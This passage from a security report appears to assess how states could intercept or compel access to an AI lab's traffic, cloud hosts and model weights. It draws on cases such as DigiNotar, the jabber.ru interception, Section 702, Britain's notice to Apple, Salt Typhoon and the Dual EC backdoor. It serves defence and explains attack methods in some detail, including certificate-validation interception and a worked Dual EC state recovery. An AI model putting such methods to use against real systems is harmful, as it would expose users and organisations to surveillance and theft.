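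An attacker can get a false certificate by controlling a certificate authority or breaking into one. In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and from 10 July issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked those it could find, but its records had no trace of one that covered all of Google's sites. An attacker used that certificate to impersonate Google through most of August. *Black Tulip*, the final report of the investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the rest seemed to be relays that hide a user's location. The attacker had probably sent people to the false site by feeding forged answers to DNS servers. Several traces placed the intruder in Iran, but they do not prove that the government was responsible.

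DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a physically secure room, but *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) found that they all belonged to one Windows domain with a weak password. The intruder also made certificates for Windows Update, Mozilla's add-ons site and the CIA. Browsers let any trusted authority vouch for almost any site, so DigiNotar's password put websites at risk even though their owners could do nothing about it.

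Another way is to add a root certificate to the victim's computer so that it trusts a new authority. Internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers in 2019 to install one from the government, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it in their browsers. Russia's security service, the FSB, has done this covertly. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes a campaign against foreign embassies in Moscow that has been under way since at least 2024. Microsoft tracks the group responsible as Secret Blizzard, and the US government identifies it as a unit of the FSB. The group worked from inside Russian internet providers, probably with the help of the country's lawful interception system.

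When a diplomat's computer went online, it reached a captive portal, the kind of page hotels use to control access to their wireless network. Windows then opened a browser to test the connection, and the attackers redirected it to their own site, which probably displayed a certificate error and urged the user to download a program posing as a Kaspersky antivirus installer. The provider's position in the network let the attackers deliver the program, but the user still had to approve it. Once approved, the program added two root certificates, set Firefox to trust them too, loosened the firewall and created an administrator account. Microsoft believes the attackers could then read most of the victim's browsing, including some passwords and login tokens.

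The third way is to intercept the check an authority makes before issuing a certificate, which requires neither a break-in at the authority nor a mistake by the user. Most authorities issue a certificate to anyone who can show control of the domain name, for instance by placing a random number at a web address where the authority can fetch it. This fetch happens before the site has a certificate to protect it from interception. An attacker who controls the path to the server can therefore answer in its place and receive a valid certificate.

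This probably happened to jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service hosted in Germany. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that its administrators had moved it there to avoid Russian surveillance. On 16 October 2023 one of them saw a warning about an expired certificate, although every certificate on the server was current. According to the investigators' account in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023), somebody had obtained extra certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, and was decrypting the main type of user connection at both hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode. The interceptor had failed to replace one of these certificates before it expired.

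The investigators found no sign of a break-in on the servers. At Linode, they found an extra machine on the route that handled the intercepted connections itself and forwarded other traffic. At Hetzner, the server had lost its physical network link for 19 seconds on 18 July, the day Let's Encrypt issued two of the false certificates. They confirmed 90 days of interception and thought it might have lasted six months. During that time, the interceptor could have read stored messages and sent new ones from any account whose connection was intercepted.

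ValdikSS suspected that German police had ordered both companies to cooperate. Neither company nor Germany's domestic intelligence agency had answered The Record by the time it published its story. Vesselin Bontchev, commenting on Schneier's *Messaging Service Wiretap Discovered through Expired TLS Cert* (2023), thought an intrusion at the two hosts was much more likely. Simultaneous changes inside two separate companies fit a legal order better than an intrusion, but nobody has confirmed that there was an order.

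### What the defences leave open

Encrypting every connection by default defeats QUANTUM's insert technique and the Great Cannon's script. An attacker can still block traffic or exploit whatever remains unencrypted, such as a browser's first request to a site or the connection test that Secret Blizzard hijacked. Sites can tell browsers to use only encrypted connections on future visits, but the first request of the first visit remains exposed. Mail servers often start a connection unencrypted and then offer encryption, and a man-in-the-middle can keep the connection unencrypted by deleting the offer.

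Public certificate logs, a response to cases like DigiNotar, are append-only lists of the certificates that authorities issue. The main browsers reject a certificate from a public authority unless there is proof that it is in a log. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates that nobody on staff requested. The false certificates for jabber.ru had been in the logs since April 2023, but nobody was checking. Logs can shorten an attack but cannot prevent it. According to *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, most programs other than browsers never check for proof of logging, so an attacker could use an unlogged certificate against them. Browsers also don't require proof for certificates issued under a root certificate that someone has added to the computer. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than today's, so sending the proofs would take much more data.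 Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a Chrome programme to solve this problem.

Authorities now also check control of a name from several places. Attackers had obtained valid certificates by announcing false routes, which divert traffic for an address to the wrong network, sometimes in only one part of the internet. *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers set common standards, therefore required checks from distant locations. All 22 authorities that voted supported it. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* have required at least four remote locations since June 2026 and will require five from 15 December. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and one may fail to confirm the main location's result. With five remote locations, an attacker has to fool the checks from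 the main location and at least four of the five remote ones.

Checking from six locations seriously hinders a state that diverts traffic from afar, but it doesn't stop one that controls the cable into the server's building, because all six requests arrive over that cable and the attacker can answer each of them. The new rule would probably not have protected jabber.ru. A certificate authority may also reuse a successful check for up to 200 days, a limit that will fall in stages to 10 days in 2029, so an attacker who briefly controls the path may be able to obtain certificates for months.

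A better defence against this attack is a DNS record that names the one account, at one authority, that may request certificates for the site. Let's Encrypt already honours such records, and every authority must do so from 15 March 2027. The attacker would then have to steal the account's key or tamper with the record. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) criticises the design for recommending signed DNS answers without requiring them. This matters because the CA/Browser Forum rules let an authority treat a failed lookup as permission if the site doesn't sign its DNS records, so an attacker might only need to make the lookup fail. Even with signatures, a government may be able to order the domain's registrar to replace the signing keys, or order the authority to issue the certificate.

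Programs can also refuse every key except those on a built-in list, which is called pinning. Chrome had such a list for Google's own sites in 2011, and a warning from Chrome to a user in Iran exposed the DigiNotar attack. Browsers later dropped a scheme that let any website pin its keys, partly because a site that lost its keys would lock out its visitors. A lab can make the machines on its own network trust only the lab's private authority, so a break-in at an outside authority like DigiNotar would not affect them. On an ordinary laptop, however, Chrome ignores its pins when a certificate comes from a locally added root, so Secret Blizzard's method gets past both pinning and the logs.

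Signing a software update protects the file even if the connection is compromised. A false certificate for Windows Update would have let DigiNotar's intruder impersonate the download server, but Windows would still have rejected an update without Microsoft's signature. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, passed that check with a forged signing certificate. Signatures give less protection to someone installing a program for the first time, who may get both the program and the key for checking it over the same connection. An attacker can also block updates to keep a computer on a version with known flaws.

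### Staff abroad, software and customers

Lab employees who travel face much the same risk as the diplomats in Moscow. Their laptops probably hold no model weights, but may hold research notes and login tokens for the lab's code and chat systems. Microsoft advises sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or using a provider, such as a satellite service, whose equipment the host country doesn't control. The tunnel can't start until the laptop is online, and Secret Blizzard attacked in the time between the two. A lab can remove most of this exposure by blocking all other traffic until the tunnel is up and by denying employees the right to install root certificates. Staff then can't use networks with login pages, so they need another connection, such as a satellite terminal.

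At home, the machines that build the lab's software may be more exposed. They fetch thousands of outside code packages, usually with command-line programs that don't check certificate logs. An attacker on the lab's network path who had a valid certificate for a package site could send an altered package to the lab alone. If the lab records a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved package, its machines will reject the altered copy, but they would still accept a package that was already malicious when the lab first recorded its fingerprint.

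Customer connections are the closest match to jabber.ru. An attacker positioned in front of a lab's servers with a valid certificate could read questions and answers in full instead of guessing at them from packet sizes. The attacker could also copy the access keys that customers' programs send with each request, and could change the answers. Changed answers matter most for AI agents, because a customer's computer may execute commands that the model returns. The lab could pin public keys in the software it gives customers, but many customers write their own software. Strict pinning would also cut off companies that decrypt and inspect all their employees' traffic using a root certificate they installed.

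## Legal orders to telecom and cloud companies

A state with authority over a company can often obtain by legal order what it would otherwise need a cable tap or a false certificate to get. The company already holds the data or runs the machines, so nobody has to break in. An AI lab depends on several such companies, including its phone carriers, cloud hosts and software makers. The lab can also receive such orders itself, because it stores its users' conversations.

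### What an order can demand

The least intrusive orders are for stored data, such as account records, emails, backups or chatbot conversations. If the company has only encrypted files and no key, it can't hand over anything the state can read. Orders for live traffic require the company to copy communications as they pass, sometimes for months and often through equipment the state specifies.

A demand for keys can expose people whom the order doesn't name. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. A badly redacted court file later revealed that the customer was Edward Snowden. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the government demanded the private keys that protected the connections of all of its roughly 400,000 users, and promised to look only at Snowden's account. Levison supplied the keys as an 11-page printout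 in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, which he did before closing the service on 8 August. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 but did not decide whether the government may demand such keys, because Levison had not properly raised that objection at the start. With modern key exchange, a key like Lavabit's no longer decrypts recorded traffic, but whoever has it can still impersonate the service.

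A company may also have to build a capability it lacks. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly written software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for characters specified by American intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. According to Reuters, Yahoo's own security team found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. A hired red team might find a similar program at a lab's email provider, but the few employees who knew its purpose could not legally explain it.

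In 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a modified version of the iPhone's operating system for the FBI. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The modified version would remove that limit and the delays between guesses, so that the FBI could try every code. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones accept only software with Apple's signature. Apple refused, and the government withdrew the case in March 2016 after somebody else unlocked the phone. A judge in New York had meanwhile rejected a similar demand in a drugs case. No higher American court has settled whether the government can force a company to write such software.

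EncroChat sold phones for encrypted messaging, mostly to criminals, and rented servers from the French hosting company OVH. With a judge's approval, French police copied the servers and studied them. In 2020 they used EncroChat's update system to send an implant to tens of thousands of phones. The implant copied messages before the phones encrypted them. An AI lab accepts signed updates from the makers of its operating systems, network equipment and AI chips. If a state ordered one of these suppliers to prepare a special version for the lab alone, the signature would be genuine and the update would pass the lab's check.

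Most of these powers require companies to keep the orders they receive secret. This affects any assessment that relies on questionnaires, because a cloud company that has received an order may have to give the same answer as one that has not.

### American orders and the lapse of Section 702

The broadest American power of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Once a year, the government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve a certification setting out the kinds of intelligence it wants and the rules for collecting it. The agencies choose individual targets without a judge approving each one. They serve directives on companies, which must provide whatever information, facilities or assistance the collection needs.

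Under this law, a target must be a foreigner outside the United States whom the agencies expect to have foreign intelligence. An American company counts as a US person, according to a fact sheet from Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, so the agencies may not target an American lab. They may target its foreign users, as well as foreign labs, since the definition in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) covers foreign groups and entities. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024.

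In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel. The surveillance court had ruled in 2022 that one company was not an "electronic communication service provider" under the law, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. What the company did is redacted in the published rulings, but the New York Times reported that it ran a data centre. Congress responded by extending the definition to "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that may transmit or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centres.

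The old definition depended on access to communications, which a landlord that only houses and powers other people's servers could deny having. The new definition also covers access to the equipment, which such a landlord could hardly deny. A lab that owns all its servers but rents the building therefore still has a supplier that the government can compel. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change covers a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but the promise is not part of the statute.

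Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Democrats had turned against renewal when the president chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues because the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March and transition rules preserve existing orders until they run out. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must obey their directives and remain protected from lawsuits for doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). A company can challenge a directive before the court, but the court can hold it in contempt if it defies an order to comply.

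Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that supporters want to restore the law through the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority takes over in January. That majority would probably reform the law. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and the law was still lapsed in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, which would not help a foreign lab or a foreign customer of an American lab.

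If the certification expires and Congress has not passed new legislation, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, supported by evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted 606 targets of individual orders in 2025, so the government could hardly continue compelled collection against hundreds of thousands of targets. It would not need these orders to tap cables abroad.

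National security letters do not depend on Section 702. The FBI can use them to demand subscriber details and records of who contacted whom, but not the content of messages. It does not need a judge's approval, and it can forbid the recipient to mention the letter. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. By sending one to a lab's phone carrier, it could learn which outside researchers the lab's staff were calling.

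The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction that receives a warrant to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in a Dublin data centre, and the Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress passed the Act. The Act does not require providers to decrypt data. It allows agreements through which trusted foreign governments, so far including Britain and Australia, can send certain orders directly to American companies.

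### Britain's notice to Apple

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. This may include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and each later use of the ability needs its own warrant. Notices can apply to companies outside Britain. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes them as secret orders that can force a company to change its services.

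The best-known notice concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to people's backups and photos and can decrypt them if it receives a valid order. When the setting is on, only the user's devices have the keys to most of the data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. Apple then stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. According to The Record, Apple could not legally have confirmed that a notice was the reason.

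Apple challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the two judges refused in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson, 2025). The United States also objected to the notice. Its director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered a legal review, and Britain reportedly withdrew the notice. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Britain then issued a second notice, reportedly covering only users in Britain, and Apple went back to the tribunal.

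The government still would not admit that any notice existed, but the tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that one did. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) had heard the arguments in three parts, one in public, one without the campaign groups that had joined the case, and one without the groups or Apple. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that government officials had authorised press briefings about the notice, so official confirmation would add little to what hostile states already knew. The notice's contents remain secret. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, believe this is the first time a court has publicly confirmed such an order against the government's wishes.

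The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act may not allow the government to regulate which security features a company offers. If Apple loses, an AI lab that operates in Britain could receive a notice forbidding it to let customers encrypt stored conversations with keys that the lab never sees. An assessor who had approved that design might not hear of the change.

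### Australia, China and Russia

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, or issue a notice ordering it to use an ability it already has or to build a new one. Agencies cannot legally demand a "systemic weakness", which includes a new ability to remove encryption from a whole product. A change to one target's device may still be lawful, although engineers have argued since the bill's publication that a tool for one device can usually be reused on others. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission faces up to five years in prison.

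China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret, and the law does not require a court to approve a demand. Chinese officials deny that the law obliges companies to spy abroad. An assessor cannot tell from the law's text where a company's duty ends, so a lab with a Chinese supplier has to plan for anything the supplier is technically able to do.

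A 2021 Chinese rule requires makers of network products sold in China, including foreign makers, to report a newly discovered software flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours, usually well before customers have a fix. The rule also forbids researchers to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how these reports reach bodies that work with China's main civilian spy agency. A maker that complies could therefore give the state the means to attack an AI lab without ever receiving an order about that lab.

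Under Russia's SORM system, carriers buy and install interception devices that the FSB controls from its own offices. The FSB needs a court order but doesn't have to show it to the carrier, so the carrier's staff may not know whom the FSB is watching. Even an honest carrier therefore could not give a lab's assessor a reliable list of intercepted lines. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that this arrangement lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. Russian laws from 2016 also make carriers store the content of communications for up to six months and make messaging services surrender encryption keys.

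### What a cloud host could reach

Labs rent much of their computing, and the host controls everything beneath the rented machines. The table separates what a host could technically do under a legal order from what the public record shows.

| Part of the system | What a host could give a state | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | A copy of stored weights, code and conversations | Hosts hand over stored data routinely; French police copied EncroChat's servers at OVH |
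| Key-management service | Decryption of files whose keys the host stores | Microsoft has given the FBI recovery keys for encrypted laptops; no known case involves a lab's cloud keys |
| Administrator console | A new administrator account, a copied disk, altered access rules | Technically possible; no known order of this kind against a lab |
| Memory, through the hypervisor | Weights and keys while a program is using them | Technically possible; no known order |
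| Firmware | Hidden access that survives a reinstallation | State-built implants are known; no known order to a cloud host |
| Hardware in transit | A device with a listening or control implant | NSA documents describe the practice |

The host can easily copy a disk, since it makes backup copies for customers every day, but encryption makes the copy hard to read. In a typical cloud, a data key encrypts the file, and a master key, kept in a protected device at the host, encrypts the data key. When the lab's machine needs the file, it sends a request to the key-management service, which decrypts the data key if the machine has permission. Since the host runs both the service and the permission check, it could in principle approve a request that the lab never made.

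A lab can keep the master key on its own premises and refuse suspicious requests. But a machine can't run an encrypted model, so at some point the rented machine's memory must hold both the data key and the decrypted weights. Most rented machines are virtual, meaning that a program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer among several customers. The hypervisor can read the memory of the machines it manages. Cloud companies constantly use this access to move running virtual machines to other computers, which involves copying all their memory over a network.

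Reading a large model from memory takes more work. A 2-terabyte model would fill at least 11 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and the host would have to collect the part on each chip and work out how the parts fit together. Virtual machines also often control their AI chips directly, so the hypervisor can't easily read the chips' memory. The host could more easily take the data key from ordinary memory and decrypt the file on disk. Confidential computing, in which the processor keeps memory encrypted, is meant to prevent the host from reading that memory.

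Labs that rent whole physical servers avoid the cloud provider's hypervisor but are still exposed to the provider. Each server contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets technicians restart the machine, watch its screen and install firmware remotely. Firmware runs before the operating system and can interfere with anything loaded after it. An implant in the firmware could survive even if the lab erased every disk.

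The administrator console gives the broadest access for the least effort. It is the web page or programming interface through which a customer creates machines, grants permissions and turns on logging. Hosts can restore access for a customer who has lost a password, so their staff or software must be able to override the normal login. An agency given console access this way could grant itself permission to read the weights. This might appear in the lab's logs, which the host also runs, unless the order covered them too.

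An order to read a customer's server memory would probably be secret, and it would leave the customer no network traffic or physical damage as evidence. The lack of public cases therefore doesn't show that such orders don't happen, and it makes their frequency impossible to estimate. Ordinary legal demands for stored data are common and well documented, so an assessor can plan for those with confidence.

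### Equipment diverted in transit

An NSA newsletter from June 2010, published by Glenn Greenwald, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers. Staff diverted the shipments to a secret workshop, installed implants that would connect back over the internet, repacked the boxes and returned them to the post. One implant connected back after several months and gave the NSA access to Syria's telephone network. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later sent some equipment to addresses unconnected with the real buyers to keep spy agencies from identifying the shipments.

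The method works only when a parcel crosses territory where the state can stop it, but it doesn't require the maker's or courier's cooperation. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips to catch smugglers sending them to China. A tracker shows only where a server is, but hiding one requires the same physical access as installing an implant. A hired tester cannot seize a parcel from the post, but the lab could still check how it verifies new servers before putting model weights on them.

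### Which government counts as the adversary

RAND's scale leaves out jurisdiction, but the same cloud host may be beyond one government's authority and subject to another's. An American lab whose models run only in the United States faces little risk from a Chinese or Emirati court order. It is exposed to its own government, which can also use laws unrelated to surveillance. In February 2026, the US Defense Department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its models without restrictions the company wanted to keep.

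The position changes when a lab runs models abroad, because every site that serves a model must hold a copy of its weights in memory. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. An assessor could hardly treat G42 and the state as separate parties, though his dual role doesn't show any intention to take OpenAI's weights.

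Saudi Arabia has similar plans. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt site for the American lab xAI. The same month, the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain and G42, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. Those conditions can require the operators to restrict access to the chips and report to the US government, but local law still applies to the buildings, the carriers that connect them and the people who work there.

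A Saudi draft law from April 2025 would address this problem by allowing "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil to which the law of another country would apply. Estonia has kept copies of government records in Luxembourg on similar terms since 2017. A data embassy would help a lab only if the lab trusted the host state to honour the agreement in a crisis, when the state would be most tempted to take the weights and its police could reach the site within minutes.

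Friendly democracies have such powers too. OpenAI announced a Norwegian site in July 2025, with the British company Nscale and Norway's Aker. Norway's foreign intelligence service can require carriers to copy traffic that crosses the border. An assessor might reasonably judge Norway less likely than the Emirates to abuse its position, but that judgement depends on politics and courts, which a scan of the servers cannot test.

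Labs and customers outside the United States have the opposite problem, since most large cloud companies are American. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. If a French lab rents machines from Microsoft in Paris, the CLOUD Act still applies to its data because Microsoft controls the machines. The lab itself could also be a target under Section 702 while directives remain in effect.

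AI companies' reports on government requests give only a partial view of this exposure. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, reported 71 requests affecting 132 accounts in the second half of 2024. Anthropic publishes similar counts. Both companies count requests for user data, which would not include a demand for model weights or an order sent to the lab's cloud host instead of the lab. American companies may report secret national security orders only after a delay and in broad bands, such as 0 to 249, so readers cannot tell whether a company received 200 orders or none.

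### Salt Typhoon and the risk of built-in access

A 1994 law known as CALEA requires American carriers to be able to wiretap a customer when a court orders it, and carriers maintain special systems to do this. In autumn 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into several carriers, including Verizon and AT&T, and may have reached those systems. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon.

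The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed much of this in November 2024. They said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. China could use a list of wiretaps to work out which of its agents the FBI had discovered. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had affected at least 200 American organisations and had been active in 80 countries. Allied governments said in an advisory that month that the intruders had mostly used known flaws, for which fixes existed, in routers and other network equipment.

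Security researchers had warned of something like this for years. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), written by fifteen of them, including two of the inventors of public-key cryptography, argued that a system built to give governments access adds complexity, creates a valuable target and cannot distinguish a lawful user from an intruder with the right password. In 2004 and 2005, somebody had already used such a system to tap more than 100 phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by switching on the interception software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the product for managing lawful interception, but the exchanges came with the interception software anyway. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence.

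Governments reply that the need is real and that they can control the risk. After the Apple ruling, a British spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world is no different (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The spokesperson added that strict safeguards apply and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. On this view, the notice to Apple merely preserves an ability Apple has used for years to help the police. American officials could also point out that Salt Typhoon entered through neglected routers, and that carriers would keep call records for billing even without CALEA.

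The reply somewhat weakens a common account of Salt Typhoon. The duty to provide wiretaps did not cause the breach, and much of what the hackers stole was unrelated to it. But because of that duty, networks that were already insecure also held secrets about police and counter-intelligence targets. The Greek case supports the researchers better, because the attackers there used the interception software itself to spy.

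Built-in access to encrypted data carries a larger risk than either case. A carrier can already hear ordinary phone calls, so an interception system makes existing access easier to use. But when only the customer has the key, the provider has no access that an intruder could steal until an order forces it to create some. A lab that gave its cloud host a permanent way to decrypt its weights, whether for convenience or under orders, would have to defend that access against every state and criminal group that learned of it.

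In December 2024, while Salt Typhoon was still inside some carriers' networks, CISA advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, for which neither the carrier nor the service provider holds a key. A lab can apply the same advice to staff calls and messages about research. The carrier would still have records of who called whom and when, which a government could order it to hand over or an intruder could steal.

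## Weakened cryptographic standards, from Dual_EC_DRBG to TETRA

A state can also defeat encryption without help from a carrier or cloud host. If it gets a weakness into a technical standard, companies build that weakness into their products and sell them as certified. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), an NSA random number generator that Juniper used in its network equipment.

### Why predictable numbers are dangerous

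A computer collects a little randomness from physical sources such as electrical noise, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as programs need. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. For each request, it calculates a new state from the old one, then an output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same calculation and get every later output, so a sound design makes it infeasible to work back from an output to the state.

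Programs publish some of these outputs. When a browser connects to a website, the server sends it a random value unencrypted, and often uses the same generator to pick its secret number for the key exchange. An eavesdropper who can work out the secret number from the public value can compute the same key as the server. Some signature schemes also need a fresh secret number for every signature, and an attacker who predicts one of these numbers can calculate the long-term signing key.

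### The mathematics of the back door

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points whose coordinates x and y satisfy a certain equation. Any two points can be added to get a third, and adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has 70 digits. Nobody has published a feasible way for an ordinary computer to find s from P and sP on a large and well-chosen curve.

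The standard prescribes two public points, P and Q. The state is a secret number s. To produce an output, the generator calculates s' = x(sP), the x-coordinate of the point sP, and keeps it as the state for the next request. It then calculates x(s'Q), drops the first 16 of the 256 bits and releases the other 240.

For any such pair of points there is a number d with P = dQ. Outsiders can't feasibly calculate d, but whoever chose the points may know it, because an easy way to make a pair is to pick d and multiply. Suppose this person sees an output and reconstructs the point R = s'Q behind it. Multiplying R by d gives

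dR = d(s'Q) = s'(dQ) = s'P

and the x-coordinate of s'P is the generator's next state. The attacker can now calculate every later output.

The dropped bits are a minor obstacle because the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. About half don't correspond to any point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,768 candidate x-coordinates. Each fits two points, one with y and one with −y, but both lead to the same next state. The attacker calculates the output each candidate would produce next and compares it with the generator's actual output. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q of their own and reported the results in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, the slides that made the attack widely known in August 2007. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

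The same attack works with whole numbers if we raise numbers to powers instead of multiplying points, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let Q be 5 and d be 3. Then P is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Suppose the state is 4.

- The new state is 10⁴, which leaves 18.
- The output is 5¹⁸, which leaves 6.
- The following state is 10¹⁸, which leaves 9.

The attacker sees only the 6. Its cube is 216, which leaves 9, the next state. This works because 5¹⁸ leaves 6, so 6³ leaves the same remainder as (5³)¹⁸, and therefore as 10¹⁸. The attacker can then predict the next output, 5⁹, which leaves 11. An eavesdropper who doesn't know that d is 3 would have to find which power of 5 leaves 6, which takes at most 22 tries here but is infeasible at full size.

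We can imitate the dropped bits by writing each output as five binary digits and dropping the first, which is worth 16. A released 6 could then have been 6 or 22 originally. The cubes of these numbers leave remainders of 9 and 22 when divided by 23, so the generator's state is either 9 or 22. It would next release 11 from state 9 and 1 from state 22, so if 11 appears, the attacker knows that the state was 9.

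### How Dual EC became a standard

In October 2004, while the standard was still a draft, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. The back door requires that private key. He added that one could also generate Q in an openly random way, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reproduce the exchange in *Dual EC* and write that they can hardly imagine a legitimate reason for the silence.

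Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom also described the back door, and ways to avoid it, in a January 2005 patent application. In spring 2006, academic cryptographers objected that Dual EC's outputs were slightly biased. The obvious fix, dropping many more bits from each output, would also have closed the back door, which the critics didn't know about. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without the fix. The international standards body ISO had nearly finished its own standard without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved a draft. The American delegation objected to the whole document, and ISO adopted the delegation's 153-page replacement, which included Dual EC.

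NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own P and Q, but another rule denied federal certification to any product that used user-generated values. In March 2007 NIST also added a step to the end of each request, officially to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the generator's internal state. The step also restored the attack in cases where extra random input had blocked it. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given better protection without helping an attacker.

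Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, and they did not know whether the designer had the secret number, d. Bruce Schneier's essay *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider audience that November, but NIST kept the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew d.

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to influence commercial products and standards. According to the Times, internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC and had called its lobbying of the international standards body "a challenge in finesse". NIST promptly advised against using the algorithm and withdrew it in 2014.

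By then dozens of commercial software libraries contained the generator, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely sold library from RSA Security. Matthew Green's blog post *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that RSA warned developers two weeks after the disclosures to stop using the default. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, replied that most of RSA's remaining encryption customers were federal agencies or their suppliers, and that the default had let RSA meet certification requirements.

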